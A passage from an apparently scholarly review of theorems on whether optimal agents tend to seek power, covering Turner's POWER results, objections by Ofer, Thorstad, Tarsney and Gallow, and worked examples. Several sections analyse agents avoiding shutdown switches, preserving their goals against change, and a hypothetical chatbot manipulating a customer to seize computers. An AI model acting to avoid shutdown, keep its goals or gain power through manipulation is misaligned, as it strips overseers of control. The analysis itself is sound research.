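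Copies are also easy to find in environments with a regular layout. Turner and colleagues give the example of three similar rooms, where a robot's position is described by a room number and a place within the room. Each final cycle in one room, such as standing in a corner or circling a table, has a counterpart in the other two. If one door leads permanently to a single room and another leads permanently to a pair of rooms, the pair contains a copy of the single room. We can show this without listing the cycles by swapping the room numbers and keeping every position within the room the same.

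### How large the majority is

The theorems so far guarantee only that choosing the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as choosing the smaller one. In many cases it is optimal much more often, and a small example shows why. An agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each of the three outcomes lasts for ever, and the agent maximises average reward. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes in six ways.

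| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |

Waiting is best in four of the six cases. The general result guarantees only three because it relies on a single swap, but here we can use two, exchanging candy with either chocolate or the hug. From the row with 3 for candy, 1 for chocolate and 2 for the hug, these swaps produce the second and third rows. From the last row, they produce the fourth and first. Each reward function that makes candy best can therefore be turned into two that make waiting best, and the resulting four are all different.

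*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an early post that Turner's later work superseded, observed that if the symmetry "occurs twice over", the agent is at least twice as likely to make the instrumentally convergent choice. The argument then covered only rewards drawn independently from the same distribution for every state. Turner and colleagues later proved the majority result for arbitrary distributions, but left open whether a million swaps guarantee a larger majority than one swap does.

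Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that they can. A set B contains n copies of a set A if n label swaps each exchange A with a different part of B and leave the other copies in place. Under the same condition on shared states as in theorem 6.13, the members of an orbit that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. B is therefore at least as good as A for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit.

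The proof extends the argument for a single swap. Suppose a reward function favours A and we apply one of the n swaps. The part of B that changed places with A now has the best option, while the other copies keep their old, lower values. We can therefore tell which swap was applied, and repeating it recovers the original reward function. So each reward function that favours A yields n that favour B, and no reward function is produced twice.

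With two copies, the guaranteed share is 2/3, as in the candy example, and with three it is 3/4. It is also 2/3 in the example of two rooms against one, however many final cycles each room contains. If avoiding a ghost leaves 500 final states open and dying leaves one, avoiding the ghost is at least as good as dying for at least 500/501 of every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli remark that dying immediately is average-optimal for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

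These shares include ties. If all rewards are equal, every action is average-optimal, and the bound holds even though the agent has no reason to wait. The bound depends on the ratio of options, not their number, so two final states against four give the same 2/3 as one against two. This makes the result easier to apply, because we can describe both sides in more detail without changing the bound, as long as the extra detail multiplies the options on each side by the same factor. Describing only one side in more detail changes the bound, so the bound depends on how we count states.

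Counting only whole copies can understate the advantage of the larger set. Suppose one action leads to two final states and another leads to three. Three states contain only one complete copy of a pair, so the second action is guaranteed to be optimal for at least 1/2 of the orbit. But if all five states have different rewards, each is the best of the five equally often, and the second action is optimal for 3/5 of the orbit. In general, the share should be n/(n + m) when the larger set has n options and the smaller has m. The difference shrinks as the imbalance grows. With 51 final states against 2, the proven bound is 25/26, or about 96.2 per cent, while 51/53 is higher by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

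For single final states with different rewards, the finer figure follows from this kind of counting. The general case is harder because the options may be whole sets of visit patterns, and several may tie for best. Turner and Tadepalli state it as a conjecture, and no proof appears to have been published since. The conjecture matters little for shutdown, where the smaller set usually has one member and the two formulas then give the same result.

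### What the theorems cover, and choices in a row

The theorems about POWER and optimal actions apply to environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and follows an optimal policy. Most real tasks are only partly observable. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to these tasks, but don't prove it. POWER changes continuously as the discount rate approaches 1, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. But Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to connect the results on average-optimal behaviour to discount rates just below 1.

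Another limit is that the fork test deals with one choice at a time. A majority at each of several forks doesn't guarantee a majority for the whole route. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor with ten side rooms, and the corridor ends in two more rooms. The robot can't turn back, and any room it enters locks behind it. At the first side room, walking on leaves eleven rooms open and entering leaves one, so walking on is average-optimal for at least 11/12 of every orbit. At the tenth, the figure is still 2/3. But if all twelve rooms have different rewards, walking past all ten side rooms is optimal only when one of the last two has the highest reward, which happens for 1/6 of the orbit. A robot with a randomly reassigned goal would therefore most likely enter one of the side rooms.

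The result changes if the side rooms are replaced by ten switches that all turn the robot off. There are then three final states, because being off is the same state whichever switch the robot presses. At each of the first nine switches, walking on doesn't lower the robot's average reward, even if being off has the highest reward, because the robot can still press a later switch. The robot has to choose between turning off and walking on only at the tenth switch. If the three rewards differ, walking past all ten switches is optimal for 2/3 of the orbit, and adding a hundred more switches would not lower that share.

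Whether majorities shrink over a series of choices depends on whether each choice gives up a new option. In the corridor of side rooms, each door leads to a different room that could hold the best outcome, so the shares multiply to give 11/12 × 10/11 × … × 2/3 = 1/6. A single off state has only one chance to be the best outcome, however many switches lead to it. If a reward function ranks either of the last two rooms above being off, the robot has a reason to avoid every switch it meets.

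This depends on using average reward. With discounting, a robot that gets its highest reward from being off would press the first switch, because waiting for the tenth would mean nine fewer steps of that reward. The ten switches would then no longer be interchangeable, and counting only final states would not describe the robot's first choice.

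## Environments where the symmetry is missing or depends on how states are counted

Some simple environments lack the symmetry that the theorems require. In others, whether the symmetry exists depends on what we count as a separate state. Many of the known examples come from a long online argument between Turner and a commenter who posts as Ofer. Ofer complained that the definitions and theorems are too complicated for a reader to tell which environments they cover. Turner agreed that this point needed a clearer explanation, and offered the fork test as the general rule for agents that maximise average reward.

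### The one-way street

One of Ofer's examples is a car on a one-way street, which we can picture as five parking places in a row. At each of the first four places, the car can stay or move to the next, but never go back. The fifth place is a dead end and could represent shutdown. Each place has an independent random reward from the same distribution, and the agent is far-sighted.

At the first place, staying is optimal only if that place has the highest reward of the five, so moving on is optimal with probability 4/5. The same reasoning applies at later places, with fewer left to compare. The table also gives the POWER of each place when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is close to 1.

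| Place | Places the car can still end up in | POWER | Probability that moving on is optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| Second | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| Third | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Fifth | 1 | 1/2 | no choice |

Every move permanently lowers the car's POWER, but at the first three places moving is optimal for most goals. A car that always took the action with more POWER would stay at the first place for ever, which is optimal for only one goal in five.

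The fork test doesn't apply here because the two actions don't lead to disjoint outcomes. A car that stays where it is for one step can still reach all five places, and a car that moves on can reach four of them. Proposition 6.9 doesn't help either, because no relabelling makes staying at the first place for ever match spending one step there and the rest of the time elsewhere.

Turner replied that the car still tends not to end up at the dead end, as corollary 6.14 predicts. That is true because the dead end is the best place for only one goal in five. But every other place on the street, including the first, is also best for only one goal in five, so the corollary doesn't support the idea that the car will keep its options open along the way.

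Rohin Shah, one of Turner's coauthors, gave a similar example with a reversible move after Ofer pointed out a gap in Shah's summary of the results. Suppose a car at a junction can stay there, pull into a driveway and back out later, or enter a one-way street with two parking places. From the driveway, it can still reach all four places where it could stay (the junction, the driveway and the two parking places). With uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, its POWER is 4/5 in the driveway and 2/3 at the start of the street. But each of the four places is equally likely to be best, so entering the street is optimal for half of all goals and pulling into the driveway for only a quarter. Shah corrected the summary by adding that the two actions must lead to disjoint parts of the environment.

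Both examples work because POWER averages over many goals, while the agent has only one. Keeping options open would help an agent that didn't yet know its goal, but an optimal agent already knows its goal, so it loses nothing by giving up options it would never use.

### Breaking the vase now or later

Turner and colleagues use proposition 6.9 to suggest that an agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately. Ofer objected that most reward functions give an agent no reason to spare the vase. Swapping the labels "whole" and "broken" in every state turns each goal that favours a whole vase into one that favours a broken vase, so the first kind of goal is no more common than the second. Many other goals ignore the vase.

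Turner answered that the claim was about breaking the vase immediately, and that an agent might well tend to break it eventually. In a small example that shows the difference, a robot carries a vase from a hall into a first room and then into a second room, where the robot stays. It can drop the vase on the way into either room, and a broken vase stays broken. Four states matter, since the robot can be in either room with the vase whole or broken. If their rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to rank them.

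In 12 of the 24 rankings, a far-sighted robot prefers to end with a whole vase, so it never drops the vase. In the other 12, it prefers to end with a broken vase, so it eventually drops it, and can do so on the way into either room. It drops the vase immediately, on the way into the first room, if it would rather have a broken vase there than a whole one, which is the case in 6 of these 12 rankings.

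| What the robot does with the vase | Rankings out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Drops it on the way into the first room | 6 |
| Drops it on the way into the second room | 6 |
| Never drops it | 12 |

The structure of this environment makes the robot likely to wait but doesn't make the vase any more likely to survive, so Turner is right about the immediate choice and Ofer is right about the final outcome. The vase's owner would probably care more about the final outcome.

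Ofer points out that if a goal ignores the vase, dropping it and keeping it are equally good, so the goal counts for neither side. If the vase stands in the robot's way, however, going around it takes an extra step, so the options that begin with breaking it no longer match the others in timing. Proposition 6.9 then doesn't apply, and a robot whose goal ignores the vase has a reason to go straight through it.

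### Ghosts that move at random

In the arcade version of Pac-Man, the ghosts mostly follow fixed rules. Ofer considered a version in which at least one ghost is always moving at random. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost now, he will certainly end up in one particular "game over" state. If he survives, he can't be certain of reaching any particular final state later. The final screen shows where all the ghosts are, so each of his options could lead to many different screens, each with some probability.

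Relabelling can turn a certain outcome only into another certain outcome, not into a lottery, so the options that come with surviving don't contain a copy of the single option that comes with dying. For the same reason, Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply, because it requires a second state that the agent can reach and stay in with certainty.

An environment can be random and still contain copies. Ofer asked for an example where every transition is random and the main claim still applies, and the three similar rooms can be adapted to provide one. Suppose the robot's wheels slip at random on every step, with the same probabilities in each room. Swapping the room numbers still turns each option in one room into an option in another, with matching probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular" randomness makes the condition on copies hard to meet.

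Near-copies should give nearly the same results. Turner and colleagues seem to have this in mind, since they list "almost similar" sets as a subject for future work, but they don't prove it. The argument for exact copies partly extends to near-copies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Pac-Man, if he survives, can reach any one of 100 final screens he chooses with a probability of 99 per cent. Using a near-copy in place of an exact one changes an option's average reward by at most 0.01. The proof uses the copy twice, so the total error is at most 0.02. Swapping labels therefore still turns every reward function that favours dying by more than 0.02 into one that favours surviving.

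Smaller preferences are not covered, and in some orbits they are the majority. Take a reward function that gives 0 to one screen and 1 to all the others, including the screen for dying now. If Pac-Man had perfect control, he could always survive and reach a screen worth 1, so dying would never be strictly better. If he has 99 per cent control and the remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other screens, surviving carries a chance of about 0.0001 of landing on the bad one. Dying now avoids that risk, so it is strictly optimal for 100 of the 101 reward functions in this orbit. The exception is the one that gives 0 to the screen for dying now. The advantage is so small that a slightly imperfect agent might ignore it, but it still counts in a theorem about exactly optimal agents.

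Assuming 99 per cent control is also generous when ghosts have been moving at random for thousands of steps. In the extreme case, Pac-Man's actions don't affect which screen he ends up with. Surviving is then a single lottery over screens, and dying now is better if its reward is higher than the lottery's average. With independent uniform rewards, this happens half the time, however many screens the lottery includes. So having many possible futures favours survival only to the extent that the agent can choose among them.

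### Trees, logs and goals about whole histories

Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* quotes another of Ofer's examples, in which a student records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, different sequences of actions always lead to different states. The state diagram is then a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Ofer concludes that every state has the same POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

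In a tree like this, the options after one action are a relabelled copy of the options after any other. The symmetry holds in both directions, so no action can be optimal for a majority of reward functions.

In a variation on the robot's world, much depends on what a goal can take into account. Pressing the switch still turns the robot off permanently. If the robot opens the door instead, it goes to a workshop where it chooses at every step to show a red or a blue light. In the formal model, an agent in a terminal state still selects actions, although they have no effect. A log could therefore record ten more choices of "red" or "blue" after the robot is off.

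| What the goal can depend on | Possibilities after pressing the switch | Possibilities after opening the door | Share of goals that favour the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and states over the next ten steps | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |
| States only, over the next ten steps | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Average reward over an unlimited future | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

The shares assume that the goal gives each possibility a different value. The environment is the same in all three rows. When goals can depend on actions, there is no tendency to stay on, because a robot can want any sequence of selected actions while it is off just as easily as while it is on. When goals can depend only on the sequence of states, they overwhelmingly favour staying on, because all the histories in which the robot is off are then identical. Rewards attached to single states give a weaker tendency, because a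 far-sighted agent then cares only about where it ends up.

Turner accepts that instrumental convergence disappears if we add a log of this kind and count all reward functions over the enlarged set of states. But the reward functions from the original environment still exist in the new one, as reward functions that ignore the log. If we count only those, which are a very small part of all the reward functions over the enlarged set of states, the agent avoids shutdown as often as before.

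Ofer found it absurd that a log with no influence on anything else could make the instrumental convergence thesis inapplicable. Turner answered that such a log would be a very strange object, because it would go on recording the agent's choices even after the agent had been blown up. With a security camera, the agent's choices would no longer change the recording once the agent was dead, so the usual argument for avoiding death would apply again.

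Ofer replied that a dedicated log isn't necessary. If the world is deterministic and its laws can be run backwards, the agent's actions can be worked out from the complete later state of the world, except where two actions had exactly the same effect. The agent also doesn't need to be dead in the sense of having no influence. For example, a robot shut in a box might still be able to move things inside it but not affect anything outside. If the box is a small enough part of the world, this is much like being dead, but the robot's choices still leave different traces inside the box.

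Ofer seems right that a detailed enough description of a physical world could have this structure. The theorems would then predict nothing about reward functions that can depend on every trace. Setting such reward functions aside is reasonable, because few people expect an AI system to care about the exact position of dust inside a box. But this is an assumption about goals that the environment alone can't justify.

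The same disagreement came up over a salesperson chatbot. In the comments on a forum copy of Turner's post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Ofer suggests that the state might consist of all the text written so far, including messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window. The chatbot can always output any string, and different sequences of strings lead to different states, so the states form another regular tree. Turner agrees that most goals in this tree don't favour any particular string.

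Ofer thought that a capable enough chatbot would still seek power. Suppose its reward is the money the customer pays. Some string it could output might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the computers on Earth, so that nobody can interfere with the payments. If so, an optimal policy would output that string or something that earned at least as much.

Turner replied that nothing in the world can increase or reduce this agent's ability to output strings. The environment therefore has the same structure as one in which the agent writes a string in slot 1, then another in slot 2, and so on. Most goals in that environment clearly don't favour taking over the world, so most goals in the chatbot's environment can't either. Ofer then proposed a state that gives the location of every atom in an Earth-like world, with the agent's strings appearing in it by magic.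 As long as each sequence of strings still leads to its own state, Turner's argument applies to this version too.

Ofer answered that the example concerned one particular reward function and made no claim about most of them. This is compatible with Turner's argument, which shows that counting all reward functions gives no reason to expect one string over another. A chatbot with Ofer's reward function might still get the most reward from manipulation, so the regular tree is weak evidence that a particular chatbot is safe. The tree is also regular only if no one can switch the chatbot off, because ending the conversation would make some branches stop early.

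### Splitting "game over" into many states

Pac-Man's tendency to avoid the ghost on his left depends on counting his death there as one final state. *MDPs are not subjective* considers the objection that we could equally well count this "game over" state as an enormous number of different states (5 googolplex) that happen to look the same to us. Most reward functions would then favour dying immediately.

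Turner used to accept this objection but came to think it was wrong. A trained agent receives information about the world in a specific form, such as camera images or game screens, and has a specific set of actions, such as numbers sent to its motors. These encodings and the rules by which the world changes determine the model's states. The claim that Pac-Man has 5 googolplex "game over" states is therefore a factual claim about the agent's inputs, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die at once.

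Extra states also count only if the agent can choose between them. If the "game over" screen showed a random number, dying would lead to many possible states, but Pac-Man would have no control over which one he got, so dying would still give him only one option. Suppose instead that the player enters three initials when the game ends, and that they stay on the screen for ever. Each final state then has 26³ = 17,576 versions. If the player can enter initials after every death, the proportions stay the same. The result reverses only if the player can enter them after dying to this one ghost and not elsewhere. With 500 other final states and all rewards different, dying to that ghost would then be average-optimal for 17,576 of every 18,076 goals, or about 97 per cent.

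In the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, AI safety researcher Adam Shimi objected that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the decision about what the agent will observe. A designer could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power. Shimi expected designers to avoid such extremes in practice, since an agent needs enough detail to perform well and a model needs to be simple enough to use. Reasonable encodings might therefore give similar results.

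Turner doesn't claim that there is only one correct encoding. To predict how an agent will behave, we would start with the actual environment, list the encodings that designers might give the agent, choose a distribution of reward functions for each, and apply the theorems. Turner finds it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but doesn't assert it. This procedure answers the objection that anyone can get any result by imagining extra states. It also makes the result depend on both the world and the agent's inputs, so two agents in the same building could have different tendencies because one has a better camera.

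### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the splitting of states to propose a way to make agents safe. The proposal replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by going elsewhere. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland, at every discount rate.

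Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because we could tell agents about Dreamland and let them go there. They might instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing the shutdown state with a huge network doesn't change behaviour much, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

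Dreamland isn't a counterexample to the theorems, since their conditions hold and the conclusion follows. Turner's reply about encodings covers the case where the agent's inputs don't distinguish one kind of sheep-counting from another, because Dreamland is then a single state and the proposal fails. If the inputs do distinguish them, Turner has in effect already accepted the conclusion by agreeing that Pac-Man would tend to die if "game over" really were 5 googolplex states.

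But accepting the conclusion doesn't make Dreamland a working safety measure. Suppose we keep the workshop and the garden from the robot's original world but replace the off state with a Dreamland of 98 states, and the robot can stay in any of them for as long as it likes. If all 100 states have different rewards, entering Dreamland is average-optimal for 98 per cent of the orbit. If the robot values everything in Dreamland equally, there are only three different values to compare, and the door to the workshop and garden is best for two-thirds of the ways of assigning them. Adding states to Dreamland doesn't give the robot a reason to value them differently. A robot built to make paperclips would probably value all 98 equally, because it would make no paperclips in any of them.

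This is close to the second answer in Thorstad's dilemma, and Turner's reply doesn't address it. The encodings determine which reward functions are possible, but not which of them an agent is likely to have. Thorstad is right that the shape of the shutdown state can't settle the matter by itself, but part of the counting argument survives. In the example, most goals that treat Dreamland as one outcome still favour staying out of it, because they distinguish between the workshop and the garden. We need to count the outcomes that the agent's goal treats as different, which requires knowing something about the goal.

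## Decision trees and uncertain outcomes: what holds without the Markov model

The proof that a larger set of options never loses a majority used only two facts, and neither requires the Markov model. An option's total is a weighted sum of rewards, and relabelling options and rewards together leaves that sum unchanged. Both facts remain true if we replace states with outcomes, and time spent in a state with the probability of an outcome. An outcome can be anything the agent might care about, such as a prize or the whole history of what its camera records. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

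In Turner and Tadepalli's version of the result, an agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries C, which has subsets A and B. If B contains n copies of A, and each swap that produces a copy leaves C as a whole unchanged, then B has the same n-to-1 majority as before. The requirement on C replaces the earlier one that other options share no states with A and B.

In this version, the agent doesn't need to observe the full state of the world. Suppose a robot can go through one of two doors and then open one sealed box. There is one box behind the left door and two behind the right. A separate coin toss decided which ticket went into each box: red or blue in the left box, green or yellow in one right box, and black or white in the other. The robot can't see the tickets, but it knows which lottery each box offers. Swapping red with green and blue with yellow turns the left lottery into one of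 the right ones, and a similar swap works for the other box. The right door is therefore at least as good as the left for at least two-thirds of every orbit.

The same reasoning covers longer tasks. Together, a plan for responding to observations and the hidden workings of the environment determine the probability of each possible history of observations. Choosing a plan therefore means choosing a lottery over histories, even if the agent never learns what state the world is in. But the copies still have to match exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply if the left-hand box always holds a red ticket.

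### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney objects to what earlier theorems assume about both goals and environments. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares specify how resources spent at one step produce resources at the next. Tarsney uses finite decision trees instead. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, each branch at a chance node has a fixed probability, and every path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. The agent can also choose at random, so if two lotteries are available, any mixture of them is too.

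The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that, as described earlier, must treat all outcomes alike and rule out no utility function. Tarsney adds that an agent has zero probability of valuing every outcome equally, because an agent that did would have no goals. The utilities of different outcomes may be correlated. When two branches are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

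Suppose a definition of power ranks one branch above another. Tarsney calls power weakly convergent if, under every distribution that meets the conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the lower-ranked one. Power is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch under every such distribution, and absolutely convergent if it chooses that branch with probability 1.

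Tarsney compares four definitions:

| Definition | The right branch has more power if | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the left branch offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | It offers every lottery on the left, and every small variation on each of them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It meets the condition for inclusion after we relabel the outcomes on the left | Weak |
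| Permuted interiority | It meets the condition for interiority after we relabel the outcomes on the left | Strict |

Small trees with three outcomes, a, b and c, illustrate each result.

For inclusion, suppose the left branch leads to a, and the right branch offers a choice between a and b. An agent that prefers b goes right. An agent that prefers a can get it either way, so it picks a branch at random. If no agent values a and b equally, a random agent goes right with probability 3/4.

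To illustrate interiority, suppose the left branch gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and the right branch lets the agent choose any of them. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three goes right, and would accept some risk to do so. For example, if the outcomes are worth 1, 1/2 and 0 to an agent, the left branch is worth 1/2 and the right branch is worth 1. The agent would accept any risk below 50 per cent of getting its worst outcome in exchange for being able to choose.

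Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because the extra lotteries may not help any agent that would otherwise go left. In Tarsney's example, the left branch gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The right branch offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping a and b turns the left lottery into the first lottery on the right. But agents go left if they prefer a to b and right if they prefer b to a, so the two branches are equally likely to be chosen.

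To illustrate permuted interiority, suppose the left branch gives a 60 per cent chance of a and 20 per cent each for b and c. On the right, the agent can have b for certain, a 60 per cent chance of a with b otherwise, or a 60 per cent chance of c with b otherwise. Swapping a and b turns the left-hand lottery into 20 per cent a, 60 per cent b and 20 per cent c. An agent on the right can get this lottery by picking each of its three options with equal probability, and it can vary the result slightly in any direction by changing those probabilities. With independent uniform utilities, a random agent goes right with probability 7/9. Most of those that go left like a best and b least.

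Tarsney's two results about relabelling need a correction because they allow any relabelling, not just swaps. For example, one lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and another gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Each is a relabelling of the other, so by Tarsney's definition they offer equal power, and a random agent should be equally likely to choose either. But if nearly every agent values one outcome at about 1 and the other two at about 0, about two-thirds of agents choose the second lottery, because it is better when the valued outcome is b or c. Requiring the relabelling to be a swap, as Turner and colleagues do, fixes the problem. The results for inclusion and interiority aren't affected because they don't use relabelling.

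Tarsney applies the definitions to some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, its options include the dead agent's, so survival gives it at least as much power. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney treats both cases as idealisations, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. The results therefore still depend on assumptions about the environment, which now concern how the lotteries in one branch relate to those in another.

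### Branches that power can't rank

In many pairs of branches, neither set of lotteries contains the other, even after relabelling. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair and still be even weakly convergent. The proof uses a tree with two branches. In the veto branch, the agent rules out one outcome, and the remaining outcomes are equally likely. In the boost branch, the agent makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With three outcomes, a veto gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and a boost gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

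| Utilities of the three outcomes | Best result from a veto | Best result from a boost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the veto to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses the boost to get the best chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which almost all agents are easy to please and another in which almost all are hard to please, so the probability that a random agent chooses the veto can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

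A numerical score can't avoid this problem. One measure that Tarsney considers averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give that set. The veto branch scores about 0.69 and the boost branch 0.65, but a population of agents that are hard to please would still choose the boost. POWER can rank any two states because it starts from a particular distribution of reward functions. Tarsney's result shows that a complete ranking needs some such information about goals to predict behaviour.

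An agent's choices are easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any expected utility maximiser. Near-absolute power is almost as good. If the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, the ability to bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability is worth at least 0.99.

Whether the agent will take a risk to get such power depends on how good its situation already is. If a failed attempt is worth 0, an agent that expects 0.2 without trying will accept a chance of success of just over 20 per cent, while one that expects 0.95 needs about 96 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private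 life.

Absolute power in this sense doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion, so each of them can bring about any choice of toppings. If they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one person's power would limit another's.

### Gallow's three biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives agents random desires but describes outcomes in more detail. Gallow's agent assigns a value to each "world", a way things could turn out that includes what the agent did, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. Gallow calls this a grand world decision, and uses it because a real agent may care about its own actions. For example, an agent that calculates digits of pi might not want to stop calculating to use humanity's atoms for something else.

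Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected value, that its value is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and that the values of different worlds are independent. Under these assumptions, if two acts have different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. This result compares single acts or complete plans, so it doesn't rule out instrumental convergence. Many plans may begin with the same step, so that step can be likely even though no plan has an advantage over any other.

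When there are at least three options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, so good and bad values partly cancel out. This makes an act with a certain result more likely to be the best option, and also the worst. If the values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of σ√(p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is σ for a certain result and 0.71σ for a coin toss.

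The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent probability of being chosen. Gallow also proves that in a grand world decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts. In the example with the boxes, the formula gives the left door a probability of 37 per cent if the left-hand box always holds a red ticket, and 33 per cent if all three boxes depend on a coin toss.

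The size of this bias depends on the assumption that an agent's values for different worlds are independent, which is questionable because agents usually value similar worlds similarly. Suppose an act could lead to any of a thousand worlds that differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about. The agent values all of them equally, so their values don't cancel out when averaged, and the act is equivalent to one with a certain outcome.

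Gallow's bias towards keeping choices open is often larger. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for five days, and taking a prize ends the game. If the values of the prizes are independent and have the same distribution, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5, just as the car at the start of the one-way street moves on.

These two biases can conflict, because an act that leads to more choices may also have less predictable results. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a case a commenter had described. Under Gallow's assumptions, the agent prefers a single option to any one alternative half the time, so it can't prefer that option to a whole set of alternatives more than half the time. But suppose one branch offers two certain worlds and the other offers three lotteries, each spread evenly over many thousands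 of worlds. All three lotteries are worth close to the average, so the agent prefers the smaller branch whenever either certain world is clearly above average, which happens about three-quarters of the time.

Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires. In his example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The agent can reach two worlds by keeping its desires but only one by changing them. If the values of the three worlds have the same distribution, keeping its desires is optimal for 2/3 of agents. As with waiting, the bias arises because an agent that has changed its desires can no longer use its present ones to choose between a and b.

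This is a tendency in certain trees, and Gallow describes other decisions in which an agent can best satisfy its desires by changing them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

In another of Gallow's examples, an agent that wants only paperclips gives some up to avoid information. Someone who perfectly predicts whether the agent will hand over one paperclip has already given it 100 if the prediction was yes. If the agent learns the prediction, it will keep the paperclip, since its reward is already settled. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent doesn't know the prediction, handing over the paperclip is evidence that it has received the 100. An agent that acts on such evidence would therefore give up 90 paperclips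 to stay ignorant, hand over one more, and finish with 9. Tarsney's argument that free information never hurts doesn't cover this case, because the probabilities at his chance nodes don't depend on the agent's plan.

### Why these biases may not lead to disempowerment

Gallow doubts that any of the three biases makes a catastrophe the default outcome. A plan to eliminate humanity might leave much to chance, because its result would depend on how people responded. An agent that improves its own intelligence may also be less able to predict what it will do afterwards. And a future without people might offer fewer choices, since other agents tend to create situations that call for decisions.

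A bias towards more choices doesn't necessarily favour survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds and normally distributed values, playing at least once is optimal about 64 per cent of the time. This assumes the agent values each possible ending separately. If it cares only about whether it is alive at the end, playing is optimal half the time, because half of such agents prefer to be alive and take the safe option.

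Gallow also distinguishes between an act being more likely than the alternatives and being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still unlikely to say either. Tarsney replies to a related point that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Both points seem right. Gallow's argument counts against calling catastrophe the default outcome, but the risk can still be serious.

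Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a doubt, also raised by Thorstad, about how far agents would go to get power. States seek power but don't always destroy their competitors, partly because they may care somewhat about people in other states.

### One tree under both models

Tarsney's conditions leave the branches of the veto and boost tree unranked, but Gallow's assumptions about desires can rank them, because they rule out a population in which almost everyone is easy to please or almost everyone is hard to please.

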